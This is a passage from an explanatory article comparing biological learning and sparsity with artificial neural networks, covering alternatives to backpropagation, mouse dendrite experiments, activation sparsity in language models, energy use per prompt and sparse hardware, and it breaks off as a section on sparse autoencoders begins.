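### Training a network and using it

The backward sweep is part of training. When someone uses the finished network, its weights normally stay fixed, and signals run from the input through the layers to the output. The trained toy network, for example, computes its answer with its four new weights and without an error signal. A language model runs forward once for each new piece of text it produces, then adds that piece to its input and runs forward again. Its output therefore feeds into the next pass, but within a pass no signal travels from later layers back to earlier ones.

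A learning method can affect how interpretable a network is only through the weights it produces. Two copies of the toy network with the same weights would behave identically, even if one had learned by backpropagation and someone had typed in the other's weights by hand. Anything a researcher could discover by studying one copy would be true of the other. The backward signals in backpropagation therefore don't by themselves make artificial networks harder to interpret than brains, where synapses carry signals one way. Different learning methods may find different weights, and some of those may be easier to interpret, but researchers have to show that by comparing the finished networks.

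In use, a brain has more two-way traffic than an artificial neural network. In the fly wiring diagram that Lin, Yang and colleagues analysed, 93.3% of neurons belong to a single group in which a signal could travel from any neuron to any other, following each connection in its own direction. The shortest route between two of them averages 4.4 steps. A strictly layered network has no such loops. Small circuits in the human cortex may be closer to this layered design, since Peng and Mittermaier report fewer loops than expected among groups of up to six neurons, but those recordings leave out the long-distance feedback between areas.

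This feedback also changes neurons' activity when it arrives, whereas the error signals in backpropagation change only the weights. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* notes that learning signals strongly influence activity in living brains. In a layered network, a researcher can explain a unit's activity by working back through the layers before it. In a brain, a neuron's activity may depend partly on the effects of its own earlier spikes, so the researcher would have to trace activity through the circuit over time.

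Researchers can also run a backward sweep on a trained artificial network, without changing its weights, to calculate how any output depends on any internal activity. They have no equivalent tool for brains. In the original toy network, the output changes by 2 for each unit of change in hidden unit 1 and by −1 for each unit of change in hidden unit 2. For each unit of change in the input, the output changes by (2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.75) = 0.25. These numbers, called gradients, are exact and take little computation even in a large model.

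An exact gradient does not explain what a unit does, because it measures only the effect of a very small change and does not show what the unit represents. For example, a ReLU unit well below its threshold has a gradient of zero even if switching it on would greatly change the output.

Neuroscientists can't calculate gradients for a living brain, because they don't know all its connection strengths or how each cell responds to its inputs. They have to disturb some neurons and measure what happens. They may not even know how large the disturbance was, as in the mouse experiments where many of the cells the laser targeted did not respond.

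One way around this is to train an artificial network to predict the responses of recorded neurons, and study that instead. A study of wiring between areas of the mouse visual cortex used such a "digital twin" to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Researchers can compute exact gradients in the twin, but how well those gradients apply to the mouse depends on how accurately the twin models its neurons.

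## How might neurons learn without sending errors back through the same synapses?

A brain could avoid the problem by broadcasting one signal to every cell, much as dopamine reaches many synapses at once in a fly's memory centre. Under a three-factor rule, a synapse changes according to the activity of the two cells it joins and a shared signal such as reward. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes how such rules also give each synapse an eligibility trace, a temporary record of its recent activity, so a later reward can still change the right synapses.

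But a shared signal doesn't distinguish between neurons. In the toy network, the outgoing weights are 2 and −1 and the error is 0.5, so backpropagation gives unit 1 a signal of 1 and unit 2 a signal of −0.5. With only a reward, unit 2 has to find its direction by trial and error, strengthening or weakening its synapses after random fluctuations in its activity that happen to improve the result. Every other neuron is fluctuating too, and Lillicrap and colleagues explain that this noise grows with the number of neurons, so learning becomes much slower in large networks.

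### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap's team proposed giving each neuron its own error signal, but sending it through separate connections with random weights that never change. They called this feedback alignment. Suppose the feedback weights in the toy network are 1 for unit 1 and 0.5 for unit 2:

| | Signal to unit 1 | Signal to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
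| Feedback alignment | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Unit 2's signal now has the wrong sign. If we draw each pair of signals as an arrow on a plane, the cosine of the angle between (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) is 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. At any angle below 90 degrees, a small enough step still reduces the error. Here, unit 1's correct change outweighs unit 2's wrong one. With the same learning rate as before, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.59, compared with 0.73 under backpropagation.

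Other feedback weights would have done worse. Weights of 0.5 and 2 give an angle of about 103 degrees, and the changes in the hidden layer would then push the output away from the target. In a large network with random feedback the angle starts near 90 degrees, so at first the hidden layer learns almost nothing useful. It improves because the forward weights gradually come to match the feedback weights, in two steps:

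1. The error changes each hidden unit's incoming weight in proportion to that unit's feedback weight. In the toy network, unit 1's activity rises by 0.04 and unit 2's by 0.02, the same 2:1 ratio as the feedback weights.
2. Each outgoing weight changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the unit's activity. The added activity therefore changes the outgoing weights in the same 2:1 ratio. A negative error would have lowered the activity instead, but a fall multiplied by a negative error is again an increase.

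This pushes the outgoing weights towards the feedback weights, whatever the sign of the error. The units' original activity also changes the outgoing weights, but in no consistent relation to the feedback. The push from each example is tiny, so alignment takes many examples.

On a standard handwritten digit recognition test, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of the digits and backpropagation 2.4%. When the researchers deleted a random half of the forward and feedback weights, feedback alignment still misclassified only 2.4%. The angle between its signals and those of backpropagation shrank during learning but never reached zero.

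*Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* notes that the method gets worse as networks get deeper, although normalizing each layer's output helps in some designs. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) tested several such methods on ImageNet, a harder benchmark in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. All of them did much worse than backpropagation.

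### Feedback weights that learn

*Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) closed most of that gap by letting the feedback weights learn as well. One of its two methods, a circuit called a weight mirror, alternates between two modes. In one, the network performs its task and adjusts its forward weights. In the other, the neurons in a layer fire at random, the noise passes through the forward weights to the next layer, and a separate set of feedback cells copies the activity of both layers. Each feedback weight then changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends.

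The toy network shows why this works. Suppose its hidden units produce independent random signals n₁ and n₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is 2n₁ − n₂. Over many trials, n₁ times the output averages 2 and n₂ times the output averages −1, which are the forward weights. If the feedback weights also decay slowly, their random starting values fade and the weights settle in proportion to 2 and −1, without any synapse transmitting its weight. Akrout and colleagues suggest that a brain could do this during sleep, in pauses between attempts at a task, or before birth.

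Their other method builds on Kolen and Pollack's 1994 algorithm. If a forward weight and its feedback counterpart always change by the same amount, and both also decay by the same fraction at each step, the difference between them shrinks, because the equal changes leave it unaffected and the decay reduces it. Unit 2's forward weight of −1 and feedback weight of 0.5 differ by 1.5. With a decay of 1% per step, the difference falls to about 0.01 after 500 steps.

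Sending weight changes between synapses would be no easier for a brain than sending the weights themselves. Akrout and colleagues designed a circuit in which a forward synapse and its matching feedback synapse can each calculate the same change locally. The change is the activity of the forward synapse's sending cell multiplied by the error of its receiving cell, and both quantities reach both synapses.

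They tested both methods on ImageNet with two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. The table gives the share of test images that each method got wrong. Sign-symmetry is a rival method whose feedback weights have the right signs but not necessarily the right sizes.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 30.1% | 22.9% |
| Weight mirror | 30.2% | 23.4% |
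| Kolen–Pollack | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Sign-symmetry | 39.2% | 33.8% |
| Feedback alignment | 97.4% | 98.9% |

Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so feedback alignment had learned almost nothing. In most layers, the angle between its forward and feedback weights stayed above 80 degrees. With weight mirrors, the angle stayed below 12 degrees.

These results make weight transport a much weaker objection to backpropagation-like learning, but the proposed circuits depend on strong assumptions. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) points out that the Kolen–Pollack method needs changes to the forward and feedback synapses to match exactly, which it calls "clearly as biologically suspect as exact weight symmetry", but it also found that the method still performed well with some noise in the changes. Existing wiring data don't show whether the brain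 meets these requirements. Cortical neurons that connect in both directions have only loosely matching synapses, but errors in Akrout's circuits travel through separate cells, so the synapses that need to match don't join the same two neurons.

### Letting activity settle before learning

In predictive coding, some neurons represent values and others represent errors, the differences between those values and what the rest of the network predicts. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the errors, then changes its weights. Whittington and Bogacz showed that such a network can closely approximate backpropagation.

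In the toy network, the input predicts hidden activities of 1 and 1.5. Now hold the output at the correct answer of 1 and let the hidden activities, x₁ and x₂, move to minimize the total squared error:

E = ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − 1.5)² + ½(1 − 2x₁ + x₂)²

The first two terms measure how far each hidden unit has moved from its prediction, and the third measures the remaining error at the output. The minimum is at x₁ ≈ 1.17 and x₂ ≈ 1.42. The hidden errors are then about 0.17 and −0.08, which are one-sixth of backpropagation's 1 and −0.5 and so in exactly the same ratio. With these activities the output would be 0.92, which is close to correct even though no weight has changed yet. Each weight then changes by the sending cell's activity multiplied by the receiving cell's error, both of which are available at the synapse.

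Predictive coding matches backpropagation less exactly in deeper, nonlinear networks. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (2026) says that predictive coding can approximate supervised learning "under certain conditions". The network also takes time to settle. One recent implementation used 10 rounds of adjustment before each weight change.

Predictive coding also needs matching weights. In the calculation above, the output error acts on the hidden units with strengths of 2 and −1, so the return connections have to equal the forward ones. But each forward connection and its return connection join the same two cells. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes learning in predictive coding as effectively Hebbian, meaning that a synapse changes according to the joint activity of the two cells it connects. Such a rule could change both connections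 equally, and if the weights also decayed somewhat, the two would converge, as in the Kolen–Pollack method.

Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model has the same two-step form, so a network can learn a sparse code of natural images without a backward pass through many layers.

Predictive coding belongs to a family of energy-based methods, in which a single quantity, called energy, measures how badly the parts of a network fit together. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes a contrastive version, in which learning lowers the energy of patterns from real data and raises the energy of mismatched patterns, so the network tends to settle into realistic ones.

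### Errors in a separate part of the cell

Pyramidal neurons in the cortex might compute errors internally, without separate error neurons. Their basal dendrites, near the cell body, mainly receive signals from earlier stages of processing. Their apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the cortex, mainly receive feedback from later stages. Hu and colleagues review models in which the mismatch between these two inputs acts as an error and changes the cell's synapses. Because the two inputs arrive at different places, the cell could process both at once, without backpropagation's separate forward and backward phases.

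The cell also needs a way to pass the error on to other layers. Strong apical input can turn single spikes into bursts, and in 2021 Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed that bursts carry the teaching signal. In their model, a synapse strengthens if the receiving cell bursts more often than usual and weakens if it bursts less often, so a drop in bursting can represent a negative error. The same axon could carry the input in its overall firing rate and the error in the proportion of bursts.

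Placing the error in the dendrites doesn't ensure that it is correct. If the feedback synapses on unit 2's apical dendrites have the wrong sign, the cell will learn in the wrong direction. *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (2026), which extends these ideas to inputs that change over time, concludes that a fully plausible version has to learn its backward weights as well.

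### Recent tests on harder tasks

By 2026, some methods that avoid ordinary backpropagation matched conventional networks of similar size on moderately difficult image tasks. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) gives results for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. Self-Contrastive Forward–Forward, a 2025 method that replaces the backward pass with additional forward passes, classified 35.7% of images correctly, compared with 35.6% for a standard convolutional network and 32.1% for direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to each layer through random weights. An older Hebbian method did much worse. Its five best guesses included the correct answer for 37.0% of images, compared with 60.7% for the standard network.

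The Forward–Forward comparison used a network with only five convolutional layers, so a tie there is weak evidence about larger models. The 2019 ImageNet experiment was more demanding, with a 50-layer network and five times as many categories. Backpropagation and its two close rivals each classified more than three-quarters of the images correctly. Because both experiments tested image classification, they don't show that a more brain-like rule could train a leading language model, which developers still do by backpropagation.

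### Teaching signals in living mice

Testing whether a brain sends each neuron its own error is difficult because researchers rarely know how a given neuron affects behaviour. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by setting each neuron's effect themselves. In each of six mice, they chose 8 or 10 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and randomly divided them into two equal groups. A computer turned the difference between the groups' activity into the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group, P+, rotated the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other, P−, rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water.

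The researchers set the target so that the mice would succeed by chance on about half the trials. In the second week of training, their average success rate stayed above 75%. The mice improved mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active. Francioni and colleagues see this as consistent with learning by "sparsification", which would also save energy.

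Throughout the two weeks, a microscope measured calcium signals near each cell body and in the same cell's far apical dendrites. The two usually rise together, so the researchers compared the dendritic signal with the level expected from the cell body's activity. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendritic signals were relatively large in P+ neurons and relatively small in P− neurons. When it was moving away, the relationship reversed. This happened in all six mice. Because the activity of these neurons moved the pattern, the researchers also checked neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, and found the same result.

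The experimenters had, in effect, given one group of neurons positive outgoing weights and the other negative ones, like units 1 and 2 in the toy network, and the dendritic signals differed accordingly. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups alike. The weights were in a computer, so no synapse could have carried them back to the neurons. The mice also couldn't change the weights, whereas feedback alignment works by changing the forward weights to suit the feedback. The result fits better with a brain that learns from experience which neurons help, though the experiment doesn't show how it learns this.

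In a second group of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the apical dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and learning was disrupted. The inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, which weakens the evidence that the teaching signals themselves were necessary, although the researchers had partly allowed for this by recalibrating the task with the light on.

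*Nature* published the study in February 2026, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences presented it as evidence of a key idea from modern AI. The study is stronger evidence for neuron-specific teaching signals, which many algorithms use, than for backpropagation itself. The dendritic signals reflected whether the error was rising or falling, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues don't know whether the signals pass from layer to layer or arise locally. They note that the results could also fit target propagation, in which feedback gives neurons a desired level of activity instead of an error. The signals might even be part of the brain's moment-to-moment processing rather than instructions for changing synapses.

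In a later experiment, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, recorded from the frontal cortex of mice learning a task and separated movement errors that the mice corrected from those they didn't. Some activity in the far apical dendrites was specific to the corrections. Dendritic activity that looks like an error signal may therefore partly reflect how the animal is responding to the error.

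Other experiments have measured which synapses change. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice. The mice spent two weeks learning to press a lever after a tone to get water, while one fluorescent sensor showed transmitter arriving at a synapse and another showed calcium activity in the receiving neuron (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*).

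Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, which is the Hebbian pattern. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours. Blocking the neurons' spikes reduced strengthening at the basal synapses but not at the apical ones.

Backpropagation applies one formula to every weight, so a cell with two rules clearly differs from it. Neither rule contains an obvious error term. The basal rule uses the neuron's own firing where backpropagation would use its error, but the two could still be related if feedback changes how the neuron fires, as in predictive coding. The apical rule is harder to reconcile with the weight mirror, in which a feedback synapse changes according to the activity of the whole receiving cell. Wright and Komiyama (2025), in *Your brain doesn’t learn the way we thought*, say they don't know exactly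 why or how neurons use different rules.

*Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how a single long-lasting calcium signal in the far dendrites of a hippocampal neuron can strengthen inputs that were active within seconds of it, before or after. This could help neurons learn from delayed teaching signals, because the synapse evidently keeps some trace of its recent activity. But an event that only strengthens synapses doesn't provide the signed error that backpropagation needs.

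### Does the learning rule change what hidden neurons represent?

Lillicrap and colleagues found that feedback alignment and backpropagation produced similar feature detectors in networks trained on handwritten digits. One would expect this when the two rules' signals point in roughly the same direction, but digits are an easy task with limited room for different solutions.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) tested backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a spike-timing rule in the same kind of network and compared the results with human brain scans. It used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pairs of images that produce different responses in a network also produce different responses in the brain. An untrained network matched V1 better than one trained by backpropagation. *Supervised Training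 Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that training networks to classify images reduced their match with early visual areas across the learning rules it tested.

Much of the resemblance to early visual areas therefore seems to come from the network's architecture, and learning to classify can reduce it whichever learning rule is used. Small differences between the rules are hard to interpret. In the second study, for instance, backpropagation and feedback alignment used different learning rates and different optimizers (the procedures that turn error signals into weight changes).

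Representational similarity also can't show whether single neurons are easy to understand. Suppose one neuron responds only to colour and another only to shape. Rotating their joint activity by 45 degrees would make both respond to mixtures of colour and shape, without changing the distances between the responses to different objects. Two learning rules could therefore produce populations that score as equally brain-like but have very different individual neurons.

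Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) found a clearer difference between rules in *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*. They compared a Hebbian rule, a form of target propagation and backpropagation on three sets of video clips with sound. Existing networks turned the clips into numbers, so the rules trained only the later layers. The researchers then froze those layers and estimated how much information the hidden activity kept about its input and about the correct category.

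For the same amount of information about the category, the Hebbian networks generally kept less information about the input than sparse networks trained by the other two methods, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy. The Hebbian rule also prevents negative weights and makes hidden units compete. When the researchers trained shallow networks by backpropagation without allowing negative weights, the results were in a similar range. The restriction on weights may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of the learning rule.

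## Are artificial networks sparse, and how does their energy use compare with a brain's?

Artificial networks often become sparse during training even when they weren't designed to. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured how many neurons output zero in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a series of MLP blocks. In the language model T5-Base, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons that use the ReLU function, which turns negative totals into zero. Before training, about half of these neurons had a non-zero output on any token, because random weights produce positive and negative totals equally often. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per block.

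In the layer that the team checked, no neuron was permanently silent, and 93.5% were active on fewer than one token in ten, so the average there did not come from a few busy neurons among thousands of dead ones. Larger models had an even lower percentage of active neurons. Widening the blocks lowered this percentage but raised the number of active neurons.

The 2.7% isn't directly comparable with the 0.5% found in the monkeys' visual cortex, because Li's team counted every output above zero. Counting only strong outputs, as the monkey study did, would make the transformer look sparser.

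Sparse activity might come from structure in the training data, since a picture or a sentence contains only a few of the things that could appear in it. To test this, the researchers trained an image transformer on random labels, and then on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. With an endless supply of random images and labels, between 10% and 20% were active in some middle layers, still far below the 50% active at the start of training. A network can therefore develop a sparse code even when its input contains nothing meaningful to represent, so sparse activity alone is poor evidence that the active neurons stand for anything a person would recognize.

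Li and colleagues suspect the training process itself. Suppose a network's output is the sum of its hidden activities a₁, a₂ and so on, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. At the start these weights are random, with an average of zero and a variance of s². If the correct output is t, the expected squared error is

t² + s²(a₁² + a₂² + …)

At the start of training, random weights push the output the wrong way as often as the right way. Any activity therefore adds to the expected error, so training reduces activity. This argument applies only at the start, because the weights soon stop being random. In T5-Base, the share of active neurons fell early in training and then levelled off.

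### Why many current models have almost no exact zeros

Most language models no longer use ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Each hidden neuron in a SwiGLU block has two sets of incoming weights, which produce two totals, u and g:

output = u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

For large positive totals, SiLU nearly equals ReLU. For large negative totals, it approaches zero without reaching it, so a total of −5 gives about −0.03, whereas ReLU gives exactly 0. Developers prefer smooth functions like SiLU because they tend to perform better and, according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), give finer control over how strongly each neuron responds.

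In *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, Ge (2026) trained a model of 1.03 billion parameters with squared ReLU neurons (a ReLU whose output is then squared) and SwiGLU neurons side by side, receiving the same input. Exactly zero outputs made up 85.75% of the total for the squared ReLU neurons and about 0.00% for the SwiGLU neurons, so the choice of function evidently determines whether exact zeros appear. Spontaneous sparsity also occurs in large, recent models. *BitSparse* (2026) reports 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters that uses squared ReLU.

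SwiGLU models have many outputs close to zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the smallest values to zero and found that they could remove many of them with little effect on accuracy, and that larger models generally tolerated more. Listing the active neurons in a ReLU model requires no cut-off, because inactive neurons output exactly zero, but in a SwiGLU model a researcher has to choose one, just as a neuroscientist does with graded firing rates.

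Changing a model's activation function after training can hurt its performance. *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that switching a SiLU model to ReLU during fine-tuning made about 80% of activations zero but left the model uncompetitive. Randomly alternating between the two functions earlier in training avoided most of the performance loss.

Developers can also train a network specifically to be sparse. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) restored ReLU in the gate and added a small penalty on total activity, much as Olshausen and Field had done for images. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden neurons per block, the average number of active neurons fell from 911 to fewer than 30, with essentially no drop in performance on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge.

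The remaining activity varied by token. Fragments of web addresses and of contractions, such as "couldn", activated the fewest neurons, and the token after them is usually easy to predict. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. This resembles the relay that Barlow imagined in 1961, which uses fewer impulses for common messages than for uncommon ones, although here a penalty on activity encouraged the network to use fewer neurons.

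### Switching on whole blocks

Many of the largest language models are sparse in a coarser way. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP block with a set of smaller networks called experts. For every token, a small network called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. The model then adds their outputs, weighted by score. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128, which gives the model some of the capacity of a sparse code.

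The unit of sparsity in these models is a whole expert, whereas in a brain it is a single neuron. A silent biological neuron still receives and combines its inputs, but an expert that the router leaves out does no computation for that token. The router also picks the same number of experts for every token, while the number of active cortical neurons varies with the stimulus. Inside an expert that does run, a SwiGLU design leaves almost every neuron with a non-zero output, so a model with 94% of its experts switched off can still use a dense code within the rest.

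A closer parallel may be Lennie's suggestion that the brain shifts a limited energy supply between regions, but neurons in less active regions still fire at a low rate.

### Noise, memory and forgetting

Bricken's thesis gives noise as another reason networks become sparse. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 1 reaches a ReLU neuron that should be silent. If the neuron's weighted inputs and bias add up to −0.1 before the noise, the noise lifts the total above zero 46% of the time, and the average output is about 0.35. If they add up to −3, the average output is only 0.0004. Training therefore pushes biases down until most neurons sit far enough below zero to block nearly all the noise. When a neuron does need to respond, a total far above zero makes it harder for noise to switch it off.

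Bricken trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons to reconstruct small colour photographs from noisy copies. Adding more noise reduced the share of neurons that were active. With strong noise, many neurons came to detect edges, as V1 cells do, or spots that differed from their surroundings, as cells in the retina do. The networks stayed sparse even after Bricken gradually removed the noise.

These experiments show that noise is enough to make this kind of network sparse. Biological neurons are noisy too, so the same thing could happen in brains, but the experiments didn't test that. The edge detectors are weak evidence that it does, because networks trained with other objectives develop them too.

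Another chapter compares attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, with Sparse Distributed Memory, Pentti Kanerva's theory of human memory. In this model, every neuron has a fixed address, a long string of 0s and 1s. The network stores a pattern in all the neurons whose addresses are close to the pattern's address. To recall something, it adds up the contents of all the neurons near a query address. Each stored pattern contributes in proportion to the number of neurons close to both its address and the query address. Bricken shows that this number falls roughly exponentially as the distance between the two addresses grows.

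Attention also uses an exponential. It scores how well each token matches a query, then weights the tokens in proportion to the exponential of their scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1, for example, give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. In trained translation models, the weights fell with score at a rate between those that would be best for Kanerva's memory under different assumptions about noise.

The two calculations therefore have nearly the same mathematical form, but nobody has shown that the brain recalls memories in this way. The similarity also doesn't make attention sparse, because the exponential gives every token some weight.

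Bricken also used Kanerva's theory and ideas from the cerebellum to design a network that forgets less. An ordinary network that learns several tasks in succession tends to lose the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Bricken's network learned to classify photographs a few categories at a time, it forgot the earlier categories gradually, while an ordinary ReLU network forgot them abruptly. Adding an existing method that protects important weights improved its performance further.

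A network that kept its most active neurons and set the rest to zero, without the other changes, did poorly, so sparsity alone did not prevent forgetting. The full design works on this task after a separate network with frozen weights has processed the images, but this doesn't establish that the cerebellum protects memories in the same way, especially while recordings give conflicting estimates of how sparsely its granule cells fire.

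### How long could a brain run on one prompt?

According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the median text prompt to Google's Gemini Apps used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, in May 2025. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses that much energy in about 43 seconds.

Google's sustainability website relies on the same analysis and warns that the figure will change with new models and habits of use. More recent estimates cover longer tasks. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, gives a typical value and a range for each kind of task:

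| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Time for a 20-watt brain to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16 to 0.99) | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 (1.1 to 34) | 14 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 (60 to 290) | 7.5 hours |

The estimate for agents is the least certain because it rests on the usage records of two people and on an assumption about how much energy a model needs to reread text it has already processed. Companies' figures for ordinary prompts are closer together. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists 0.34 watt-hours from OpenAI, 0.31 from Microsoft Research and 0.24 from Google. But OpenAI's figure is for an average query, the others are for a median one, and the prompts and operating conditions also differ.

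These figures exclude the energy used to train the model and manufacture the chips. They depend on how many people use the system, because a chip can process many prompts at once, which spreads the energy of fetching the model's weights across them. Google's figure includes machines kept idle in case demand rises, which account for about a tenth of the total, while Bahi's typical values generally exclude them.

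The brain's 20 watts are just as hard to assign to one task, because they also support seeing, breathing and everything else the brain is doing at the time. If a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by about 5%, as Jamadar and colleagues estimated, the task itself uses about 1 watt, and the Gemini prompt's 0.24 watt-hours would power it for more than 14 minutes. If all 20 watts are counted, a person who needs five minutes to write an answer uses about 1.7 watt-hours, seven times as much as the prompt.

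So it isn't clear that a brain uses less energy than a language model to answer a question. Broader claims about the brain's efficiency often compare power, not the energy used per task. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, point out that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer, but the two don't do the same work in an hour.

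### Why zeros save less energy on a chip

A biological neuron that stays silent saves the energy of signalling at all its synapses. Each synapse also stores its own strength, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from elsewhere. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most AI models, keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory. Reading from memory outside the processor takes about 100 times as much energy as reading from memory on it (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*). An artificial neuron that outputs zero therefore saves a lot of energy only if the chip can skip fetching the weights that the zero would have multiplied.

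GPUs are fast because they multiply numbers in large regular blocks, so they can't easily skip individual zeros scattered among them. Suppose a chip can skip a block of 32 values only if all of them are zero. If 90% of the values are zero, in random positions, the chance that a block can be skipped is 0.9³², or 3.4%, so the chip still does nearly all the work. With 99% zeros, it could skip 72% of the blocks.

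Serving many users at once makes the problem worse. The chip can avoid reading a neuron's outgoing weights from memory only if the neuron is silent for every token the chip is processing. If each token independently activates 3% of the neurons, only about 5% of the neurons are silent for all of 100 tokens. Processing prompts together reduces the energy used per prompt, but it also removes much of the benefit of sparse activity.

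Early gains were small for these reasons. Li's team limited an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to at most 128 active neurons per block and ran it on one of Google's AI chips, generating one text at a time. It took about 10% less time per token than the ordinary model.

Cetin and colleagues did better by writing new software for Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Their program stores the non-zero values and their positions as it computes them, which avoids a slow separate step. They tested it on a model with 2 billion parameters in which an average of only 24 neurons per block were active. Compared with a conventional model of the same size, it processed text 20.5% faster and used 17% less energy per token. Its average test score was 48.8%, compared with 49.1% for the conventional model. The energy saving was about 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

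Having more than 99% zeros thus saved less than a fifth of the energy. This is partly because the chip still has to calculate every neuron's gate to find which are zero, and because the attention layers run as before.

Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that skipping small values makes existing models without exact zeros 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast in practice. They compare this with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. That method can make generation up to four times as fast without changing the result.

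### Hardware built for sparse activity

Chips designed for sparse signals can save more energy. Zhou and colleagues describe chips that run image-recognition networks and switch off a multiplier whenever its input is zero, which reduced energy use by a factor of 1.6. Skipping directly to the next non-zero value reduced it by a further factor of 2.3.

Neuromorphic hardware imitates the nervous system more closely. Intel's Loihi 2 chip computes and communicates through spike-like events, so inactive units send no messages. SpiNNcloud's system simulates neurons on many processor cores that exchange messages without synchronizing to a common clock. Its connections are denser over short distances than over long ones.

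Such designs work best when each part's activity depends only on local information. Some sparse language models instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest neurons in each layer. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) explains that if a layer is spread over several cores, all the cores must compare values before any can continue, and this delay can cancel out the time saved.

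It is also difficult to store a large number of weights where the chip uses them, as synapses do. Zhou and colleagues calculate that holding the human brain's 10¹⁵ synaptic strengths on a chip would take 26 square metres of silicon, even with the most advanced manufacturing and only one bit per synapse. Large systems therefore have to keep most weights in denser memory elsewhere and spend energy moving them.

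Sensors avoid much of this problem because they have few weights to store. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when the brightness changes, as many cells in the retina do. Zhou and colleagues report that such cameras can cut the data leaving the sensor more than 100-fold and later computation 20-fold, compared with cameras that send complete frames. The savings depend on the scene and are smaller when the camera moves, because brightness then changes almost everywhere in the image.

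## Do sparse codes extracted from a trained network make it readable?

Most current language models are hard to interpret by looking at which neurons are active, because few neuron outputs are exactly zero and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers have therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to rewrite a model's activity as a sparse code, hoping that each active part of the code will represent one feature that a person can name. They usually justify this by the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions (the numbers that make up its activity on a token).

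### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer's activity consists of only two numbers, but the layer has to represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction on a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

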